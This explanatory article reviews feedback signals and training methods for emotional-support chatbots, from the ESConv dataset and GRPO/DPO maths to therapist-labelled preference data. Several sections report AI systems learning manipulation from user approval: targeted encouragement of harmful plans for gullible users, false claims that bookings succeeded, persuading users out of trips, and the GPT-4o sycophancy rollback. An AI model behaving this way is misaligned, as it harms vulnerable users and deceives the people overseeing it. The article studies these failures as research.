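# Feedback signals for training conversational agents in emotional support

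## Emotional support conversations and the basics of training from feedback

In an emotional support conversation, a supporter tries to ease a seeker's distress over several turns. The supporter may be a friend, a volunteer or a chatbot. These chatbots run on language models, programs that write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. General training makes a model fluent but not good at comforting people, so developers train it further.

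Much of that further training uses feedback. A person or another program judges the model's replies, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing replies, and they call the number that training tries to increase the reward. In emotional support, the only feedback is usually this number, given either once at the end of the conversation or for each reply.

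### What a supporter is supposed to do

Most of this research uses the definition of an emotional support conversation from *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). A seeker arrives with a negative emotion, an intensity for that emotion (from 1 to 5, say) and a problem behind it. The supporter knows none of this at the start, and the conversation succeeds if the intensity is lower at the end. Liu and colleagues meant the help that friends, peers and relatives give each other, and deliberately excluded professional counselling. They also wanted a program to do more than recognise sadness and answer kindly. It should find out what is wrong and help the seeker cope with it.

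Liu and colleagues divided emotional support into three stages, adapted from Clara Hill's helping skills theory, a framework for training human helpers. In exploration, the supporter finds out what the problem is; in comforting, they show empathy and understanding; and in action, they offer information or suggestions. Hill's middle stage is insight, where the helper leads the person to a new understanding of their own behaviour. Liu and colleagues replaced it with comforting because reinterpreting someone's feelings is difficult and risky for an inexperienced helper.

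The order is loose, and real conversations move back and forth. The order still matters, because advice given before exploration can miss the problem entirely. Liu and colleagues give the example of telling a seeker to take a relaxing walk before learning what happened, which may offend or even harm them.

Supporters use strategies within these stages, and researchers label each message with its strategy. The shares below are of the 14,855 supporter messages in the dataset Liu and colleagues built.

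| Strategy | What the supporter does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks about the problem, preferably with open questions | 20.9% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | Points to the seeker's strengths and encourages them | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | Proposes ways to change things without giving orders | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | Shares a similar experience or feeling | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | Puts the seeker's feelings into words | 7.8% |
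| Information | Offers facts, resources or answers | 6.1% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | Repeats the seeker's account more concisely | 5.9% |
| Others | Exchanges pleasantries, or does anything not listed above | 18.1% |

Questions cluster near the beginning of conversations and suggestions come later, while the comforting strategies keep a fairly constant share throughout. Nobody claims the list of strategies is complete. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ESCoT*, followed counsellors' advice and added six strategies from Hill, including summarising the whole conversation and assigning homework. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, found that supporters combined two or more strategies in 17.7% of their turns.

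### The ESConv dataset

To build their dataset, ESConv, Liu and colleagues recruited crowdworkers to chat in pairs, one as seeker and one as supporter. Would-be supporters first had to pass a tutorial on the stages and strategies, and only 425 of 5,449 applicants did. Before writing each message, the supporter picked a strategy from the list, and these choices became the dataset's labels. About three quarters of the conversations were about something the seeker was going through at the time. The most common problems were ongoing depression, job crises and break-ups.

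Seekers gave ratings at several points:

| When | What the seeker rated | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Intensity of the negative emotion | 1 to 5 |
| During the chat, after every two new supporter messages | Helpfulness of those messages | 1 to 5 stars |
| After the chat | Intensity of the negative emotion, again | 1 to 5 |
| After the chat | Supporter's empathy and understanding | Five-point scale |
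| After the chat | Relevance of the supporter's replies to the topic | Five-point scale |

In an example conversation from Liu and colleagues, a student has just learned that their school has closed because of the pandemic. The student's anxiety starts at intensity 5. The supporter asks why the student is frustrated, offers reassurance and says they would have felt the same. The platform then asks the student whether the messages helped. Next, the student brings up the final exams, and the supporter restates the worry and suggests talking to parents or a close friend. By the end, the student's anxiety has fallen to 2.

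Across the dataset, the mean intensity fell from 4.04 to 2.14. This large drop probably overstates how much the supporters helped, because Liu and colleagues kept only 1,053 of the 2,472 conversations they collected, and a fall of at least one point was among the criteria for keeping one. The study also had no control group, so nobody knows how much better the seekers would have felt after twenty minutes of any friendly chat. In 130 conversations, the intensity had not fallen but everything else looked good. The researchers reviewed these, found that the seeker had usually reversed the scale and rated how positive they felt, and corrected most of them by hand.

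The star ratings have a different weakness, which is that they skew high. Four out of five are 4 or 5 stars, and only about 4% are 1 or 2. The ratings therefore provide many examples of good support, but few examples of bad support for training a model on the contrast between the two.

According to CoAI Group's data repository, *Emotional-Support-Conversation* (2021), a second round of collection brought ESConv to 1,300 conversations and added topics such as procrastination and sleep problems. Most later datasets are synthetic. The survey *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026) lists one with 65,000 dialogues and another with 11,177. Both are much larger than ESConv, but a language model wrote the seeker's lines, so they contain no ratings from a person who took part in the conversation.

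### From imitation to feedback

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to turn a language model into a supporter. The developer shows the model a conversation so far, x, and the reply y that a human supporter gave, and training raises the probability of that reply token by token:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BlenderBot, an open chatbot that was small even at the time. Crowdworkers who talked to both versions preferred the fine-tuned one by 73 to 20, with the remaining comparisons tied.

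Newer models have gained less from the same training. In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of seven to eight billion parameters on ESConv. All three came closer to the human wording but scored lower on EmoHarbor, a benchmark in which the model talks to a simulated seeker: on a five-point scale, Qwen-2.5 fell from 2.10 to 1.58, Qwen-3 from 2.59 to 1.54 and Llama-3 from 2.99 to 1.66. Results differed on a second interactive benchmark, ESC-Eval, where Qwen-2.5 rose from 1.27 to 1.97. The most likely explanation is that recent models already comfort people about as well as briefly trained crowdworkers do, so they have little left to learn from copying crowdworkers.

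Feedback offers a way past imitation, because the model writes its own replies and learns from how others judge them. Judges can often pick the better of two replies more easily than experts can write a good one. The usual recipe therefore begins with pairwise choices and fits a reward model to them, meaning a model that scores replies in place of a human rater. The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

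P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here r(x, y) is the score of reply y in conversation x. If two replies have equal scores, a judge is equally likely to prefer either. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores so that the replies judges chose come out as the probable winners. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every reply in a conversation would not change these probabilities. A score of 7 therefore means that judges would probably prefer the reply to one scored 6 in the same conversation, not that the reply is good.

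*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, combined three steps in what became the standard order: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, estimates the expected score. The difference between the actual and expected results is called the advantage. PPO makes choices with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. It also limits each update so that, at a typical setting, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than before the update, raising its probability further does not improve the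 training objective. In the paper's simulated robotics tasks, the average score was 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, where 0 is the score of a random policy. Developers of language models usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because a reward model is reliable only on replies that resemble its training data.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does away with the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for training on mathematics problems. For each prompt the policy writes several replies, and their average reward serves as the expected score:

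advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the same seeker and a judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

1. The mean is 0.5, so the replies lie −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 away from it.
2. The squares of these distances are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. Their average is 0.05, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.224.
3. Dividing each distance by 0.224 gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

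Training then makes the last two replies more likely and the first two less likely, most strongly at the extremes. Every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage. (The calculation divides the squared distances by four, the size of the group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would shrink the outer advantages to about 1.16.)

The advantages do not depend on the absolute level of the scores. Scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 produce the same four advantages, so GRPO rewards the best of four bad replies as strongly as the best of four decent ones. Scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 also produce them, although gaps that small may be just noise in the judge's scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias by giving extra weight to prompts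 whose replies scored almost alike. If all four replies score exactly the same, the policy learns nothing from them. *OR Else* (2026) lists group size and the diversity of the rewards among the factors that determine how informative the estimate is.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It takes pairs of a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻ and trains the policy to minimise

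−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where π is the policy, π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, σ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β a setting that controls how closely the policy stays to the copy. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a substitution: the score of a reply is now how much more likely the policy has become to write it. Each update raises the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. DPO is cheaper and more stable than PPO. In its basic form it learns from a fixed set of pairs, however, and Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, note the usual objection that such data can stop matching what the policy now writes.

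### Sparse feedback and scalar feedback

All of these feedback methods rely on a judgement, and in emotional support that judgement is usually poor in two separate ways. Researchers often raise both problems together, although the remedies are different.

Feedback is sparse when it comes rarely. In the ESConv example, the student's emotion intensity fell from 5 to 2 over the whole conversation. The reassurance could have caused the drop, or the suggestion to talk to someone, or simply having a person ask. Working out which replies caused an outcome is called credit assignment, and a rating at the end doesn't help with it. A developer can still run GRPO by having a policy hold four whole conversations and scoring each one at the end. But every token of every supporter turn in a conversation then gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a clumsy remark in an otherwise good conversation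 along with everything else. This problem arises in practice, since the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026) describes an early system that took its reward from ESConv's emotion intensity. Star ratings during the chat also leave some doubt, because the platform first asked the student for one just after the reassurance and the self-disclosure, and that rating had to cover both.

Scalar feedback is a single number without reasons. Suppose a seeker writes that a partner of six years has just moved out. One reply recommends joining a sports club to meet people, and another remarks that everybody goes through break-ups. A judge might well give both 4 out of 10. The first reply gives advice too early, before asking a question or two, and the second dismisses the seeker's feelings instead of acknowledging them. In the worked example above, the reply with a score of 0.4 gets an advantage of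 −0.45 whichever of these faults it has, and training makes all its tokens less likely, including those in any good opening sentence. Ye and colleagues, who train on written critiques alongside scores, make this ambiguity a central part of their case against purely scalar rewards.

Giving every reply a star rating would solve the sparsity problem, but a two-star rating still wouldn't show what was wrong with the reply. A page of comments from the seeker after the chat would explain a great deal, but would come only once per conversation.

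The policy can still learn despite both defects. If early advice keeps scoring below the group average, the policy will eventually give less of it, and over enough conversations, training will distinguish the helpful turns from the useless ones. But this takes many conversations, and the ones that count involve people in distress.

### Why a comforting reply has no answer key

Much of this difficulty disappears in mathematics. The training data for DeepSeekMath's reward model came from a rule that checked whether the final answer was correct. The obvious equivalent for emotional support is to compare the policy's reply with what the human supporter did. Zhu and colleagues tried a version of this with a GRPO reward that measures how closely the policy's sequence of strategies matches the human's. If the human only asked a question, but the policy offers reassurance and then asks a question,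 the match is 0.5 because one of the policy's two strategies is extra.

Training brought the models closer to the human choices, but the best of them still reproduced the human's exact sequence in only 33.5% of turns, compared with 0.67% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. This fifty-fold gap is unlikely to reflect an equal difference in how well the models comfort people. *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports exact matches of only 4% to 14% for five language models, yet the strongest models outperformed the human supporters. Part of the mismatch is stylistic, since language models write longer turns and use more strategies in each. The rest suggests that several replies can work equally well at the same point in a conversation, and that the dataset records only the one a particular crowdworker wrote.

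Comparing a reply's wording with a human's also works poorly. Liu and colleagues tested a version of their chatbot that chose a strategy before writing. It scored slightly lower than the plain fine-tuned version (5.35 against 5.45) on BLEU-2, a measure of how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human one, but the people who chatted with both preferred it by 51 to 34. A reward for comforting replies therefore has to come from the judgement of the seeker, a therapist or a model standing in for one of them.

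## Ratings and reactions from real users

The person seeking support is the natural first choice of judge, because nobody else feels the distress and a chatbot already in use can collect its users' judgements with almost no extra work. These include deliberate feedback, such as ratings, and by-products of use, such as whether someone comes back the next day.

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
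|---|---|---|---|
| Star rating | How good the last few messages, or the whole chat, felt | During or just after the chat | Scores bunch near the top, so bad support hardly shows |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or annoyance strong enough to make someone press a button | Just after a reply, if the user bothers | People who press the button differ from those who don't, and agreement pleases |
| Distress before and after | The change in how bad the seeker feels | At the end of the chat | Strong feelings often ease without help, and relief may last an hour |
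| Next message | The seeker's immediate reaction | After every reply | "Thanks" may be a polite exit, and a good question may bring tears |
| Session length | How long the chat held the seeker | At the end of the chat | A long chat may mean engagement, a crisis or dependence |
| Return visits | Whether the seeker wants more | Days later | Someone whose problem is solved has no reason to return |
| Wellbeing weeks later | Whether life got better | After weeks | Everything else in the seeker's life affects it too |

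The table lists the signals roughly from fastest to slowest. Feedback collected within seconds reflects only a first impression. Finding out whether the seeker's life improved takes weeks and gives the developer a single number for dozens of conversations. That number means little without a comparison group.

Session length and return visits are the hardest signals to interpret, because a high value can be a good or a bad sign. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. In one group of conversations with severe dependence, users exchanged between 40 and more than 300 messages with Claude, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. A reward for long sessions would give these conversations high scores.

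A subtler problem with thumbs ratings is that the mix of people who give them changes. As models improve, fewer users have a basic failure to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones even if the conversations themselves haven't changed. Sharma and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why troubling conversations became more common in Claude's rating data during 2025. Ratings also depend on who uses the chatbot. If AI support is better only for people who choose it, as the title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) indicates, then an app's own users will give it higher ratings than people sent there by a clinic or an employer.

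### From distress ratings to a training signal

ESConv's distress ratings, taken before and after each chat, come closest to a direct measure of success. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the reward as the starting rating minus the final one, so a fall from 5 to 2 earns 3.

Hong and colleagues trained the policy offline, on recorded conversations, so its replies were never tested on anyone during training. This is reassuring when the users would be people in distress. But crowdworkers wrote the replies in ESConv, and a policy can't learn good support from records that contain little of it, so they improved the records. They reasoned that a language model may not produce the best reply in the middle of a conversation but can often identify a weak one afterwards, using the seeker's reaction. Their method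 therefore also uses the seeker's next message without anyone having to score it.

The procedure expanded the 1,053 conversations to five times their number:

1. GPT-3.5 reads a finished conversation, picks out three supporter messages that could have been better and rewrites them. The program chooses one of the three at random and cuts the conversation off there.
2. A version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 100 of the original conversations writes the rest, playing both sides. Without fine-tuning, language models tended to make people too agreeable. Now and then, a version trained only on the least successful quarter of conversations takes over, so that the new data include seekers who are hard to console.
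3. GPT-3.5 estimates how distressed the seeker is at the end. Its prompt contains a few real conversations with their ratings, followed by the new one. The starting intensity carries over from the original conversation.
4. Offline reinforcement learning trains a model of seven billion parameters on the old and new conversations together.

In one of the original conversations, a student complains that their parents pressure them too much to do well at school. The supporter answers that the parents surely just want what is best. GPT-3.5 generates feedback that this reply may invalidate the student's feelings, with a suggestion to say that the student sounds overwhelmed and ask how the pressure makes them feel.

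The last step uses two estimates. Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if the policy adds token a to the conversation so far, s, and V(s) is the reward to expect from s if the policy continues as well as it can. Training pushes the estimates towards these equalities, where s′ is the conversation after the new token and any answer to it:

Q(s, a) = r + γ V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all tokens a

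The reward r is zero until the conversation ends, and γ discounts rewards that lie further ahead. Because each estimate leans on the one after it, the final fall in distress works its way back to earlier messages. A good opening question can earn a high value even if its own conversation went badly, provided that similar openings led somewhere better in other conversations. The trained policy then reweights the tokens that an ordinary fine-tuned model, π_β, would have written:

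π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) × exp(α [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

With α at 1, a token that leads to a one-point smaller fall in distress than the best token keeps 37% of its original weight relative to that token. The algorithm also lowers its estimates for replies that the data barely cover, because nothing in the records would correct an overestimate.

Fifteen people then talked to five chatbots, three times each, and rated them:

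| Chatbot | Fall in distress | Helpfulness (1–5) | Comforting (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted to reason first | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the best original conversations | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on conversations invented from scratch | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the best rewritten conversations | 1.4 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on rewritten conversations | 1.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

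The rewritten conversations appear to account for some of the gain and the reinforcement learning for the rest. But the difference between 1.4 and 1.7 is small compared with the ratings' standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.9. Each participant also chose a problem from the dataset and talked about it every time, so their distress was probably milder than a real seeker's and partly acted.

The distress estimates are a bigger worry. Few conversations in ESConv ended badly, so the prompt has few rated examples of failure. The simulated endings can also be odd. In one example from Hong and colleagues, the student asks about free counsellors, the supporter claims to be one, and the student leaves cheerful and grateful. A model that judges distress from the transcript would probably record a large fall in distress, and training would reinforce the false claim along with everything else the supporter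 said.

### What training on approval can teach

Training on users' judgements reinforces whatever improves those judgements, whether or not it helps the users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how harmful this could be in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

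Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't fit the usual training methods, such as DPO and GRPO, because a user normally sees and rates only one reply. DPO learns from pairs of replies, and GRPO averages scores across a group of them. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples. In each round, the policy talked to users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations that received especially positive or negative feedback. They then used the updated policy in the next round.

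In the therapy setting, a simulated user describes a problem and a strong wish to do something harmful about it, such as taking drugs, stealing or hurting someone. The policy answers once, and a language model playing the user then rates how satisfied the user is. In the first experiment, every simulated user approved of encouragement, and within a few rounds the policy learned to give it. It stopped mentioning the consequences and gave advice on carrying out the plan.

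Most people who confide in a chatbot about drugs would not give it a good rating for recommending them. The second experiment therefore had two kinds of user. Gameable users, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, gave a thumbs-up when it endorsed the harmful plan. Non-gameable users, whose descriptions implied independence, rewarded sound advice. After training, the model encouraged the gameable users and gave the others appropriate advice. It gave opposite answers to two users whose descriptions were nearly identical except for their character traits.

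This happened even when only 2% of the users were gameable, and the effect showed little sign of fading at smaller shares. To see why, suppose that 20 users in 1,000 are gameable and approve only of encouragement, while the other 980 approve only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement gets 20, and giving each group what it favours gets all 1,000. The majority's good judgement protects the minority only if the model has to treat everyone alike, but a language model can adjust each reply to what the user has written. The result also held when the descriptions left out the word "gullible".

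Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The second was a veto: another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to flag harmful behaviour
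- a written set of principles
- a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off
- a version that kept the flagged conversations as examples of what not to do

Vetoes often helped, but none worked reliably. In the therapy setting, the veto caught most of the blatant cases, but the policy learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In a travel-booking setting where the chatbot's booking tool kept failing, the veto stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

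The damage was also hard to detect. On standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. Adding safety data improved harmful models' test scores but did not stop the harmful behaviour. Another language model could recognise the bad replies in the therapy setting, but only when it read replies to the kinds of users who had appeared in training, and outsiders rarely have access to such replies.

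All the users in these experiments were simulated. They approved of harmful encouragement because their instructions made them do so, and each therapy conversation lasted for a single reply. Williams and colleagues answer that their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users behave this way. That seems fair, but a commercial chatbot also learns from other rewards at the same time, and the experiments don't show how strong those would have to be to outweigh users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

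### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

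A made-up example shows how a useful extra signal can end up favoring flattery. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward based on users' thumbs ratings gives them 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward counts for half of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. At 60% the two replies tie, and at 70% the flattering one scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. Only the weighting has changed, and each reward may look sensible when developers test it alone. OpenAI said that each change in the update had looked beneficial individually.

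OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on user reactions, as the training had. In A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Automated evaluations also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

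It is uncertain how much of this was due to the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, listed new training data and changes to the chatbot's memory among the update's other components, and didn't isolate the effect of any of them. The Decoder, citing New York Times reporting, gives more weight to return visits. It reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success, and that the update won its A/B tests because users came back more often. OpenAI also wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had called the update too sycophantic.

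In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it does less about a chatbot that people keep wanting even though it does them no good.

The problem does not seem limited to one update. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude for signs that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The comparison is observational, so it does not show how the same users would have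 rated a more careful reply. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them, and wrote that the words had not really been theirs.

### Experiments on liking and benefit

Randomised experiments avoid this problem because they give comparable people different chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half.

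People who talked to the agreeable version rated its replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were also more certain that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends, by about half a point. In a companion experiment, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and a single AI reply. Both of these effects were larger there, at two points and one and a half points respectively.

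The experiment has no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving version persuading people to blame themselves. The live conflicts were also ambiguous, and some participants may well have been in the right. Neither problem undermines the result that matters most for training, which is that people gave higher ratings to the chatbot that took their side, whether or not they deserved its support.

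In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied warmth instead of agreement and followed people for much longer. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary its warmth, they used a steering vector, a fixed pattern that they added to the model's internal activity or subtracted from it. Adding it made the chatbot joke, claim to have feelings and show a personal interest in the user, while subtracting it made the chatbot cool and formal. Half the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the rest discussed British politics.

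| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cool ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (no reliable difference) |
| Mood just after a chat | +2.5 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations |
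| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations (no reliable difference) |

The warm chatbot did better than the cool one on every fast signal except helpfulness, but the wellbeing measures showed no benefit. Its lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they grew to like the cool ones. A developer who collected ratings only after first conversations, as is common in training, would therefore overestimate how much people like a warm chatbot in the long run. Sadness at parting increased over the month. In 23% of participants, it grew while their liking for the chatbot declined, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 11 who discuss personal matters with a warm chatbot instead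 of politics with a cool one.

Both liking and attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting and dropped at the strongest one. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak.

Participants who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to a chatbot only once, while the politics group had improved by the same comparison. So emotional chats may simply have taken time from more beneficial conversations, although participants were not randomly divided between the two studies. They were also ordinary adults talking to a general-purpose model on a schedule, so the study provides little evidence about people who turn to a purpose-built support chatbot when they are distressed.

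Ratings can also fail by showing no preference. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 to answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or wanted advice. It answered each post once by default, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend more often agreed with the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist more often offered another way to see it.

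Chi and colleagues then showed a sample of 90 replies to 94 adults without training in counselling. On a scale from 0 to 4, these adults rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist's 2.78. They also noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. A reward model fitted to such ratings would get almost no signal favouring either style. The study didn't measure whether the friend's agreement does any harm, and agreeing with someone who has been treated badly can be the right response. The raters were also judging replies to strangers, and the posters themselves might have felt differently.

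### Why user feedback is still worth having

The seeker's opinion is still necessary. A therapist reading a transcript can tell that advice came too early, but not whether the seeker felt understood. The same sentence can comfort one person and sound patronising to another, and only the person who received it can say which. Without this feedback, a developer would be training the agent on other people's guesses about how seekers felt.

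Complaints seem to be more trustworthy than praise. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days between releasing the faulty update and deciding to act. Professionals' ratings also have limits. In Chi and colleagues' study, the two trained raters agreed well on whether a reply was soothing (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but much less on whether it endorsed the poster's view (0.40).

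The question users are asked also matters. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warm chatbots more likeable and engaging but no more helpful, so training on helpfulness ratings would have encouraged warmth less. Ratings after the twentieth session would also have favoured warmth less than ratings after the first. Asking people whether they felt understood would still have rewarded warmth, because participants scored the warm versions about 10 points higher on a measure of feeling connected and understood, yet they were no better off a month later. Seekers are the best judges of how a conversation felt, but that doesn't mean they can judge how it will affect them.

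Chi and colleagues recommend combining users' ratings of the experience with checks by trained raters or language models for specific behaviour such as endorsement. A developer can also use feedback without making it part of the reward. If a thumbs-down only sends a conversation to a human reader, the reader still learns that the seeker was unhappy, and the policy isn't directly rewarded for flattering people to avoid a thumbs-down.

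## Therapists' judgements and the reward models trained on them

Trained counsellors can catch faults that seekers overlook, such as a reply that simply endorses one side's account of a quarrel. But a reward model needs tens of thousands of comparisons, and counsellors' time is expensive. The therapists who checked one dataset earned about $60 an hour.

Some companies pay for expert judgement on this scale. Sword Health, a digital health company, has a private reward model trained on about 30,000 samples of clinical psychologists' preferences (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026). It is cheaper to have experts write down what makes a good reply and a language model score the replies. Zhang and colleagues did this in February 2025 to build PsyCoPref, a public dataset of about 36,000 comparisons between replies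 to people seeking counselling.

### How PsyCoPref turns expertise into labels

Specialists in social work and psychiatry on the research team helped write seven principles for a good reply:

| Principle | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| Empathy | Reflects the client's feelings and treats them as legitimate |
| Relevance | Refers to the client's own situation instead of giving a stock answer |
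| Clarity | Uses plain language and stays brief |
| Safety | Avoids anything that could harm or distress the client |
| Self-exploration | Helps the client examine their thoughts and feelings, for instance with open questions |
| Autonomy | Supports the client's control over decisions and confidence in making changes |
| Stage of change | Explores motives with someone undecided, and protects the progress of someone who has already changed |

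The last three come from counselling theory, while the others would suit almost any chatbot. The rest of the work was largely automatic:

1. The researchers gathered 26,483 client messages from existing datasets, on 42 topics ranging from anxiety to military life.
2. For each message, they drew four language models at random from a pool of 20, and each model replied in the role of a psychotherapist.
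3. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5 on each principle. The average of the seven scores became the reply's overall score.
4. The researchers paired replies whose overall scores were at least one point apart and labelled the higher-scoring reply as the preferred one.

The researchers discarded pairs of replies whose average scores were too close, because it may be hard to say which reply is better. For example, if the four replies to a message average 4.57, 4.14, 3.43 and 2.86, the best reply is paired with each of the two weakest, and the second best is paired with the weakest. The other three pairs are discarded. The filtering left 34,329 pairs for training. The 2,324 test pairs contain only the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each message.

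Experts shaped the criteria, but language models wrote every reply and GPT-4o supplied every label. Zhang and colleagues also chose to average the scores across principles, which can hide a serious fault. A reply that scores 5 on six principles and 1 on safety averages 4.43, so it would rank above a reply that scores 3 on everything. They accept that the weights should ideally depend on the case.

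The principles also don't cover whether a reply recognises that someone may need medical care. In one of the paper's examples, a client fears that strangers are poisoning them and that relatives will kill them. Both replies shown explore these fears sympathetically, but neither suggests a psychiatric assessment.

### What the therapists confirmed

Zhang and colleagues hired two psychotherapists to judge 200 of the pairs. The therapists agreed with each other on 174 (87%). One matched the dataset's label, which was GPT-4o's choice, on 184 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. If neither therapist called any pair a tie, both must have rejected GPT-4o's choice on 10 pairs.

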